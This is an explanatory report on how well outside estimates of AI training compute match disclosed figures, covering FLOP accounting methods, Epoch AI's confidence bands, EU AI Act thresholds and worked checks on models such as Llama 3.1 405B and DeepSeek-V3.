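# How accurate outside estimates of AI training compute have been

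## What is being estimated, and how an estimate is scored

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run that produces an AI model. It is a rough measure of the model's scale, and it tends to rise with what the model can do and what it cost to build. Some developers publish the number, or enough about the run for anyone to work it out. The developers of the largest models often publish neither. OpenAI, for instance, withheld the training compute of GPT-4 when it released the model in 2023. For such models the public has only outside estimates, which people without access to the developer's records work out from public evidence. Their accuracy can be checked in at least some cases, because developers sometimes release the true value later and estimators can test their methods on models whose compute is public.

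### What goes into the number

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP is a total, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed. Some authors count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two, which alone changes a total by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts it as two, to match how chip makers usually state speed.

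The largest training runs take more than 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% of that speed, one H100 would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 of them would need about a month.

A language model's training compute depends mostly on its number of parameters and the number of tokens it processes during training. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and tokens are fragments of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each token requires a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per parameter, so doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the model's parts, so compute depends on the active parameters, meaning those used for each token. The active parameters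 can be far fewer than the total, so an outsider who learns only the total can easily overestimate the compute.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they ran) by the peak speed of each chip and by utilization, the share of that peak the run achieves. Chips in a large run fall well short of their peak, partly because they spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at 30–50%. Developers seldom publish the figure. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the fields of its database of AI models, shows a value for only 63 of 3,731 models.

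Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, is one of the better documented cases. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens using 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. Epoch AI gets roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP whether it starts from the parameters and tokens or from the chip-hours.

Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, which has usually taken most of the compute, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek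 used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on the stages after pretraining. They take this as a sign that the balance may be shifting toward those stages, in which case an estimate that covers only pretraining would miss more of the total.

### Who makes the estimates, and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, maintains a database of 3,731 models, which it calls the largest public database of its kind. Of these models, 1,429 (about 38%) have a value for training compute. Epoch AI takes the value from the developer's own publication where it can and otherwise estimates it, in some cases from partial hardware information, benchmark scores or leaked sources. SemiAnalysis, a firm that publishes research on the chip and data-center industry, and individual analysts on forums such as LessWrong also publish estimates. These estimators are not fully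 independent. Epoch AI acknowledges, for example, that its figure for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reporting. Two estimates may therefore agree because they rely on the same leak.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer's legal duties can depend on how much compute it used to train a model. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text of the Act as of July 27, 2026, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless its developer can show otherwise. The model is then classed as having "systemic risk", and the developer has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and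 the Commission can enforce these duties with fines from August 2, 2026.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, arguing that the existing one would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

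The legal duty to estimate falls on the developer, who has the records. Outside estimates have a secondary role. Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to describe how training compute has grown, and they belonged to an expert pool that gave the Commission input on its guidelines for developers. They also proposed that regulators infer compute from benchmark scores to find models whose developers had failed to notify anyone. If regulators did this, the accuracy of outside estimates would affect whom they investigate.

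Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, shows how much information a regulator would have to work with. Epoch AI marks only one of the 33 models, Inflection-2, as resting on a total that the developer reported directly. For eight others, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no number and judges only that the compute was probably above the threshold. It left another 22 models off the list because it believed they were below the threshold, though it could not confidently rule out that they were above it.

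*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists verifiability by external actors as one advantage of using training compute as a regulatory measure. That is somewhat different from saying that outsiders can estimate it well. Erben and colleagues make the same point in a later paper with the same main title, but they count among the verifiers companies that rent out computing power and can see how much a customer used. An analyst with only a press release and a few benchmark scores is in a much worse position to judge training compute.

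### Why errors are ratios

The error factor of an estimate is the estimate divided by the true value, or the true value divided by the estimate, whichever is larger. An error factor of 1 means the estimate was exact, and 2 means it was double or half the true value.

Suppose a model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and one analyst guesses 10^24 while another guesses 10^26. Both are off by a factor of ten, but in percentages the low guess is 90% off and the high one is 900% off. A low guess can never be more than 100% off, so scoring by percentages would favor analysts who tend to guess low.

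Ratios also suit these estimates because an estimator usually multiplies several uncertain quantities together, so the errors multiply too. If the chip count is 1.5 times the true value and the training time is twice the true value, the total will be three times too high. Errors can also cancel. Someone who assumes double the true number of chips and half the true utilization will get the right total, so a good score on one model doesn't prove that the estimator's assumptions about the run were correct.

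The error factor doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low, which can matter a lot near a threshold. If a model's true compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate three times too high still puts it on the correct side of the EU's threshold. An estimate three times too low comes out at about 7 × 10^24, which makes the model seem exempt.

### Epoch AI's confidence bands

Epoch AI labels each record with a confidence band. Since June 2024, it has defined the band as a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, according to its *Changelog*.

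| Label | 90% interval | Range around an estimate of 10^25 FLOP | Example of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | nothing, or only the utilization |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 | the number format that the chips used |
| Speculative | within a factor of about 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | both the hardware and the training time |

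The factor of 31 is one and a half orders of magnitude (10 to the power 1.5). A Speculative band therefore covers nearly a thousandfold range from bottom to top, so a true value inside it is only weak evidence of skill. If the labels are right, one in ten true values should fall outside their bands, so a single miss is not in itself a failure.

Epoch AI assigns the labels according to which inputs are uncertain and by how much. If utilization is the only unknown and its true value lies in the usual range of 30–50%, any guess in that range puts the estimate off by a factor of less than 1.7, well within the Confident band. MedBERT, a medical language model, gets a Likely label. Its developers trained it for a week on a single V100 chip but did not report the numerical precision or whether they used the chip's faster matrix circuits, which could change the compute by a factor of four. GPT-4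 is Epoch AI's example of a Speculative estimate, because the training time and the hardware both came from secondhand reports.

Two things complicate any test of the bands. The label describes whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is most uncertain. According to Epoch AI, that is typically the compute, but it can be one of the others. Confident records also include values that Epoch AI copied directly from the developer, so counting how many Confident records fall within a factor of three would make the estimates look more accurate than they are.

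The labels also vary from page to page. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI uses "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative", and labels GPT-4 "Low-precision". If "Low-precision" corresponds to "Likely", as seems natural, the same estimate has a band of 10 in one place and 31 in another.

### What a disclosed figure covers

A disclosed figure is a value that the developer states for training compute, or for all the inputs needed to calculate it. Scoring an estimate against a disclosed figure makes sense only if both count the same things. Training compute usually means the compute used in the run that produced the released model, excluding earlier experiments and failed runs, but developers do not always say what they counted.

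Epoch AI's convention is slightly unclear. In its main description of the method, it counts pretraining, including that of any base models the developer used as components, and records fine-tuning in a separate column. In its guide to the database fields, it instead defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning. The difference hardly matters for older models, because fine-tuning took little compute compared with pretraining. It matters more for a model like R1. If the later stages take 20% of the total, an estimator who gets the pretraining exactly right still has an error factor of 1.25 against the full figure. If they take half, the error factor is 2.

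The EU's definition is broader. In the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, cumulative compute includes the compute used for all activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Under the European Commission's July guidelines (2025), developers should count the compute used to generate synthetic training data (text that another model writes, for example) unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100. Developers should also count the compute behind any existing model weights that they merge into the new model or use as its starting point.

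Developers may leave out evaluations and safety testing, exploratory research, failed experiments in generating synthetic data, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade answers in reinforcement learning. They may also leave out the training of the parent model in distillation, where a model is trained to imitate another, usually larger one. By the same reasoning, an abandoned training run would not count, since nothing from it ends up in the released model.

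An outsider who multiplies parameters by tokens leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU's rules count. The estimate can therefore fall below the developer's figure under those rules even if every input is right. The shortfall would look like an estimation error even though the two figures measured different things.

Developers do not have to be exact either. The European Commission lets them use any method, provided that the result is, in their best judgment, accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate", and it expects them to document their assumptions. One reason for the margin is that a developer may have to estimate before training is complete. A developer who reports 10^25 FLOP is within the margin if the truth lies between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, which corresponds to an error factor of at most about 1.4. (The guidelines are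 not legally binding, but the European Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.)

This is far tighter than Epoch AI's Confident band, as expected, since developers have the records. If a disclosed figure is itself uncertain by up to 30%, there is no real difference between an outside estimate with an error factor of 1.1 and one with 1.3. The EU's rules don't automatically give outsiders more figures to check against, because developers report to the Commission, which has undertaken to protect any confidential business information it collects.

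### Which tests count for most

The best evidence comes from dated estimates, which are outside estimates published before the disclosed figure appeared. The estimator had to find the inputs as well as multiply them, and could not adjust the result to match the disclosed figure. But dated estimates exist only for models whose developers later disclosed a figure. Those developers may also have been more open all along, which would have made their models easier to estimate and would make estimators look somewhat more accurate than they are.

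A held-out test is somewhat weaker. Researchers take models with known compute, fit a method to all but one of them, and check how closely it estimates the withheld value. Epoch AI did this for its technique of inferring compute from benchmark scores, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model was among those it withheld. The fitting procedure cannot use the withheld value, but the researchers know it and could, even unintentionally, choose the version of the method that does best. The method may also do worse on closed models than on the models in the test, because developers of closed models may train more efficiently or in different ways.

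Partial disclosures are weaker still, because they only limit what the training compute could be. They include a developer's statements about cost, chip count or how a model compares with another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Converting that to FLOP requires assuming a price per chip-hour and a utilization, and reasonable people will assume different values. From a similar remark about the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, in which the top is about nine times the bottom. An estimate within such a range can still be several times too high or too low. An estimate derived from the developer's remark, as this one was, will also agree with the remark even if the estimate is wrong, so the agreement doesn't test its accuracy.

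Recalculation tests something different from all of these. When a developer publishes both the inputs of a training run and its total compute, anyone can calculate the total from the inputs and compare it with the published figure. Close agreement is good evidence that the formulas and the bookkeeping on both sides are sound. But the developer has supplied the inputs, and finding them is most of the difficulty for a closed model. Even a perfect record at recalculation would therefore not show how well outsiders estimate compute without published inputs.

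## Two ways of calculating compute, checked on documented training runs

An analyst can estimate training compute from the model, by counting the arithmetic operations its training required, or from the hardware, by calculating how many operations the chips performed. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) credits Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez with introducing both methods in *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI article. A few developers have published enough about a training run for outsiders to apply both methods. These runs show how much the two results tend to differ when the inputs are right, and how large an outsider's error can be when an input is wrong.

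### Counting operations

The usual formula for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Text that the developer uses twice counts twice.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model reads the text and produces a prediction. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training software works back through the model's layers to find out how to change the parameters. For each layer, it calculates how the prediction error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the layer below. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP.

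Updating the parameters takes arithmetic too, but the software does this only once per batch of tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a batch held 16 million tokens for most of the training of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model. With batches that large, the update adds a negligible amount of arithmetic per token.

The 6 is an approximation, and it can be too high or too low. Some parameters aren't used in arithmetic. The embedding table, for example, converts each token into a list of numbers just by looking them up. Including these parameters can noticeably inflate the estimate for a small model. Epoch AI counted the compute for the original 2017 Transformer layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. That model has 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 1.4 times as much. Most of the difference comes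 from the embeddings, which make up 29% of the model's parameters. In Llama 3.1 405B, an embedding table has about 2 billion parameters, or 0.5% of the total, so including it has almost no effect on the estimate.

The formula also leaves out the arithmetic in attention that involves no parameters. Attention is the step in which the model relates each token to the other tokens in the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 trillion per token. The formula gives 2.43 trillion, about 8% too low. The shortfall is larger for longer texts and tends to be larger for smaller models.

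There is also a question of what to count. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. Their chips then perform more than 6 operations per parameter, but analysts usually count only the arithmetic that the model itself requires. (Meta avoided this recalculation for Llama 3 when training on texts of 8,000 tokens.)

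Epoch AI prefers operation counting whenever it has the inputs, because the hardware method typically requires an assumption about utilization. But the resulting estimate can change if the inputs change. For example, Epoch AI used parameter and token counts to estimate 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 4 Behemoth while Meta was still training the model, and described the figure as preliminary.

### Calculating from the hardware

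The hardware method uses a different set of inputs:

training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. The developer may report the chip-hours, or the analyst may have to calculate them from the number of chips and the training time.

One of Epoch AI's examples is Image GPT, a model that OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI reported training one version, iGPT-L, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, which is 60,000 chip-hours on an older Nvidia chip. It did not give the number format or the utilization, so Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format, for which the V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilization of 30%. The resulting estimate was 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

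The number format is how the computer stores each number. A format with fewer bits is less precise, but chips can calculate faster with it. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16 and, according to Nvidia, at 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP in either format, so the format does not affect operation counting, but it can double the result of the hardware method.

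The gap was wider on older chips. Epoch AI published average peak speeds for the chips researchers were using each year, so that analysts could fill in missing hardware details. The 2020 average is 58 trillion FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 420 trillion for 16-bit numbers, about seven times as high. Epoch AI suggests assuming 32-bit numbers for work before 2019 and 16-bit numbers for large models from companies. Nvidia's specification sheets also list a peak speed roughly twice as high for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Epoch AI notes that this higher speed is relevant only for running models, so an analyst who uses it in a training estimate will be off by a factor of about two.

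Utilization is harder to estimate. The values that Epoch AI collected for large models include 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 39% for Google's GShard and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. An analyst who assumed 40% for all three would have overestimated GPT-3's compute by a factor of 1.6, been nearly exact on GShard's and underestimated LaMDA's by a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI's original guide suggested 30% for large language models, the bottom of the range that Epoch AI now calls typical.

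A published utilization figure depends partly on a count of the operations the model requires. Nvidia's formula divides that count by the number of operations the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. The figure also usually describes training while it is running normally, so utilization over the whole run will be lower if the chip-hours include time lost to crashes and restarts.

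### The 2022 comparison

Sevilla and colleagues collected the training compute of 123 notable AI systems. Where the original paper gave no value, they estimated it from the operations or the chip time. When calculating the uncertainty of their growth trends, they allowed for errors in these estimates by multiplying each one by a random number between one half and two. They chose that range because it matched the differences they found when applying both methods to "a few papers".

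For this comparison they cite an earlier version of Epoch AI's guide, which says the two methods differed by at most a factor of 1.7, so the factor of two and the factor of 1.7 are not separate findings.

The result is encouraging, but it rests on a handful of models, all from before 2022 and so from before developers trained large language models in 8-bit formats. It also measures how well the two methods agree, and both could miss the same thing, such as a training stage that the developer never mentioned. Still, the methods use mostly different inputs, so their agreement is better evidence than two analysts getting the same answer from the same formula.

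### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all of its parameters, so there is no difference between active and total parameters. Meta gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Operation counting gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25.

For the hardware method, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours. A revised version of *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the same number. Assuming 40% utilization and the 16-bit peak speed:

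(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 1.16 times Meta's figure. The same chip-hours would give 3.8 × 10^25 at a utilization of about 35%.

Meta reports higher utilization than that, with 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% when training on very long texts. The published numbers are still quite consistent, because downtime and the compute used for attention can explain most of the difference. Meta writes that it spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training and counted 466 interruptions over 54 days. If the chip-hours include the lost time, a utilization of 41% during normal training could drop to about 37% over the whole run. Counting attention the way Nvidia does raises the total from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have required 38% utilization.

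### What a match with Meta's figure is worth

Epoch AI and Meta both give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI calculated its figure from the parameters and tokens. Meta probably did the same, because its figure matches the 3.79 × 10^25 from the simple formula (6 × parameters × tokens) and not the 4.1 × 10^25 from the count that includes attention. If Meta did use the simple formula, the two figures would agree even if the factor of 6 were wrong.

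None of this proves which formula Meta used. In a passage on choosing the model's size, Meta calculates that the best use of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would be a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 4.0 × 10^25 for that combination, so Meta may have counted slightly differently when planning the run.

The same problem affects older models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists training compute of 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP for DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters, 325 billion tokens) and 5.63 × 10^23 FLOP for DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.34 trillion tokens). Both values equal 6 × parameters × tokens to every digit shown, so comparing the formula with them would give an error factor of 1.00 without testing its accuracy.

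Meta's chip-hours allow a better test. Meta reports a speed of 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip when training on 16,384 chips. At that speed, 30.84 million chip-hours come to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP with no downtime, or 4.0 × 10^25 if Meta lost 10% of the time. The count with attention, 4.1 × 10^25, falls between the two. If Meta had misstated the tokens or the chip-hours by a factor of two, the results would not have agreed this closely. The test is a weaker check on the number of operations per token, because Meta had to count those operations to calculate the speed.

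The token count is also somewhat uncertain. Meta trained the model on about 800 billion tokens of long texts near the end of pretraining, and one passage suggests that these came after the 15.6 trillion. Including them would raise the total by about 5%, which is small compared with the errors outsiders make on closed models but enough to make the third digit of a "known" value unreliable.

### DeepSeek-V3

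DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a harder test because it is a mixture-of-experts model that DeepSeek trained partly in an 8-bit format. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. Operation counting gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It has slower connections between chips but the same peak speed in the 8-bit and 16-bit formats. DeepSeek splits its chip-hours by stage:

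| Stage | H800-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 |
| Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

An outsider who knew the total chip-hours and had read that DeepSeek trained in 8-bit might reasonably use the 8-bit peak speed and assume 40% utilization. This gives 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 2.4 times the count. The 16-bit peak speed at the same utilization gives 4.0 × 10^24, or 1.2 times the count. By that count, DeepSeek's chips achieved about 17% of their 8-bit peak, or 33% of their 16-bit peak.

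DeepSeek could have run its chips well and still had this very low 8-bit utilization. It used mixed precision, so the chips did only some of the arithmetic in the 8-bit format. Faster arithmetic also doesn't speed up the memory or the network, so the chips spend a larger share of their time waiting. DeepSeek writes that communication between servers was a bottleneck it had to engineer around. The usual utilization range of 30–50% comes largely from 16-bit training, so an analyst who applies it to an 8-bit peak will probably overestimate the compute.

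The count covers only the 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, while the 2.788 million chip-hours also include the later stages, which took about 4% of the time. Using only the pretraining hours lowers the 16-bit estimate to 3.8 × 10^24, or 1.15 times the count. DeepSeek's chip-hours exclude earlier research and test runs, as the usual definition of training compute does.

The comparison is a little weaker than it seems. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 H800-hours, and 14.8 times 180,000 is exactly 2,664,000, so the company may have multiplied a measured speed by the number of tokens instead of adding up the hours from its logs. If it did, a mistake in the token count would carry over into the chip-hours, and the two methods would still agree.

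### Five runs at the same assumed utilization

*A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* gives enough detail to repeat the calculations for two earlier models. Meta trained LLaMA 65B, its largest first-generation Llama model, on 1.4 trillion tokens using 2,048 A100 chips for 504 hours. BigCode, an open research project, trained StarCoder, a programming model with 15.5 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens using 512 A100s for 624 hours. Including Llama 2 70B, whose inputs appeared earlier, the comparison covers five runs.

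The hardware estimates in the table below all assume that the chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. For the A100, that peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s. The last column gives the utilization at which the hardware method would match the count.

| Model | Operation count (FLOP) | Hardware estimate at 40% (FLOP) | Ratio | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.2 | 47% |
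| StarCoder | 9.3 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.5 | 26% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 1.1 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 | 33% |

The two methods agree within a factor of 1.6 on all five models, without any adjustment for the particular run. The choice of 40% has little effect on this result. At 30%, the figure in Epoch AI's original guide, the largest ratio is also about 1.6, though it comes from LLaMA 65B instead of StarCoder. This agreement is consistent with the 2022 finding and extends it to a model with nearly 50 times the compute of Llama 2 70B.

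StarCoder's implied utilization is slightly below the range that Epoch AI calls typical. Some of that gap may come from how the formula treats attention, since StarCoder is the smallest of the five models. Five runs are a small sample, and their developers all published more than most do. Developers of closed models may achieve higher utilization, or may use chips with which there is little public experience. I would therefore expect the factor of 1.6 when the chip-hours and number format are known, and consider it optimistic otherwise.

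### How far a wrong input moves the result

All of the calculations above started from published inputs. The next table shows what happens when one of them is wrong.

| Mistake | Example | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters instead of active parameters | Trinity Large | 31 times too high |
| Total parameters instead of active parameters | DeepSeek-V3 | 18 times too high |
| 32-bit peak speed for a 16-bit run | Average chip in 2020 | about 7 times too low |
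| 8-bit peak speed with 40% utilization | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.4 times too high |
| 40% utilization when the run implies 26% | StarCoder | 1.5 times too high |
| Including embeddings in a small model | Original Transformer | 1.4 times too high |
| Chip-hours for all three Llama 3.1 models instead of one | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 times higher than with the right hours |
| Leaving out attention | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.09 times too low |

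Confusing total with active parameters is by far the worst of these mistakes. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion total parameters, 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens. The correct count, which uses active parameters, is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using total parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The same mistake would put DeepSeek-V3 at 6.0 × 10^25.

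A wrong guess about utilization causes a much smaller error. If the true value is between 25% and 60%, an analyst who assumes 40% will be off by a factor of 1.6 at most. An analyst who has reliable chip-hours but doesn't know the utilization is therefore better placed to estimate compute than one who knows a mixture-of-experts model's total size but has to guess how much of it is active.

Epoch AI recommends using both methods where possible as a sanity check. Chip-hours are especially useful because the chips cannot have performed more operations than their peak speed allows. For DeepSeek-V3, 2.788 million H800-hours at the full 8-bit peak come to 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The mistaken count of 6.0 × 10^25 is three times that limit, so checking it against the chip-hours would reveal an error. The *UberWeb* table gives no chip-hours for Trinity Large, so it doesn't allow the same check.

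Using the wrong peak speed is harder to catch. For DeepSeek-V3, using the 8-bit peak gives an estimate 2.4 times the operation count, only slightly outside the range Sevilla and colleagues considered normal. An analyst could easily attribute the difference to utilization.

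## Estimates inferred from benchmark scores, checked on models with known compute

If a developer reveals neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, an analyst can't use either formula. Epoch AI then estimates compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MMLU, for example, covers school and university subjects, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions. Models with more training compute tend to score higher, so a score is some evidence of compute. Epoch AI considers this method more speculative than calculating from training details.

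### From a score to a compute figure

For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) of score against compute, using several models whose compute is known. The curve is flat at the bottom, where models score about as well as guessing, and at the top, where few questions are left to get right. To estimate an unknown model's compute, Epoch AI finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches that model's score. It repeats this for every available benchmark and takes the median, so that one odd score has little influence.

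The choice of curve comes from an earlier study, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*. There, sigmoids fitted to smaller models predicted the scores of models with ten times the compute, with an average error of 6 percentage points. That sounds accurate, but small errors in a score become large errors in compute when the curve is read in reverse. According to Epoch AI, scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rise by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. In that range, an error of *d* points in the score therefore changes the compute estimate by a factor of:

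10^(*d* / 12)

An error of 6 points changes the compute estimate by a factor of 3.2, though this conversion is rough because the 6 points come from a different benchmark. Even an error of 3 points, about the uncertainty Epoch AI reports for Llama 3.1 405B's GPQA Diamond score, changes the estimate by a factor of 1.8.

Taking the median over several benchmarks reduces this kind of noise, but it doesn't help when something raises all of a model's scores together, such as a better training recipe. It also doesn't help much if most of the benchmarks are on a flat part of their curves. Below 10^24 FLOP, for instance, most models barely beat random guessing on GPQA Diamond, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish between them.

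### Why Epoch AI left out less efficient models

Developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute, so a curve that includes models with outdated methods will give estimates that are too high for modern models. Epoch AI therefore fitted a curve to Meta's Llama 3 models alone and kept only reference models on or above it. It reasoned that the closed models whose compute it wanted to estimate, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were probably more efficient than Llama 3.

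This removes the worst mismatches, but the remaining models still vary widely in efficiency. In Epoch AI's own evaluations, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% on GPQA Diamond and Llama 3 70B scored 38%, although DeepSeek-V2 used about a sixth as much training compute by operation count. The limit also works in only one direction, so if a closed model is more efficient than the average reference model, its estimate will still tend to be too high.

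### The held-out test

Epoch AI withheld four models one at a time and, in a separate round, the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Withheld | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error factor | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 | too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 | too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 | too high |
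| Llama 3.1 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 | too low |
| Llama 3 8B, with its family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 | too low |
| Llama 3 70B, with its family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 | too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with its family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 | too high |

Four of the seven estimates are within a factor of two, five are within a factor of three, and all are within a factor of ten. Epoch AI gives an average error factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The simple average of the seven rows is also 2.2. The interval probably describes the spread of individual errors, since the rows range from 1.1 to 4.6.

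These are good results for a method that uses no information about the training run, but the seven rows are weaker evidence than seven independent tests would be. Llama 3.1 405B appears twice, so there are only six models. The rows also share most of their reference models, so a flaw in the curves would affect several rows at once. When Epoch AI withheld only one Qwen model or only the largest Llama, closely related models may have remained in the fit, whereas a closed model usually has no close relatives with known compute.

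Withholding the whole Llama 3 family comes closer to that situation. The average error factor for those three rows is 2.1, no worse than for the other four. But the method got the gaps within the family badly wrong, estimating that the 70B model used 57 times as much compute as the 8B model, when the true ratio is about 9. The test may also have been slightly easier than it looks. The Llama 3 models set the efficiency limit, so if Epoch AI kept that limit in this round, the withheld models still influenced which others went into the fit.

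The number of rows within a factor of three depends on the compute figure used for Llama 3 70B. Elsewhere, Epoch AI lists the model at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a compromise between the operation count of 6.3 × 10^24 and a hardware estimate of 9.8 × 10^24. With that figure, the error factor would be 2.5 instead of 3.2, and six of the seven rows would be within a factor of three.

The method wrongly put two models, Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its other five estimates were on the correct side. Llama 3.1 405B was the only withheld model above the threshold, so the test shows very little about how often the method would miss a model that is above it.

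### Why newer models are harder

Reference models go out of date quickly. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared developers' published scores for 30 open models and found that GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 points a month among models of the same size. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, using reference models six months older than the model being estimated would make the estimate ten times too high.

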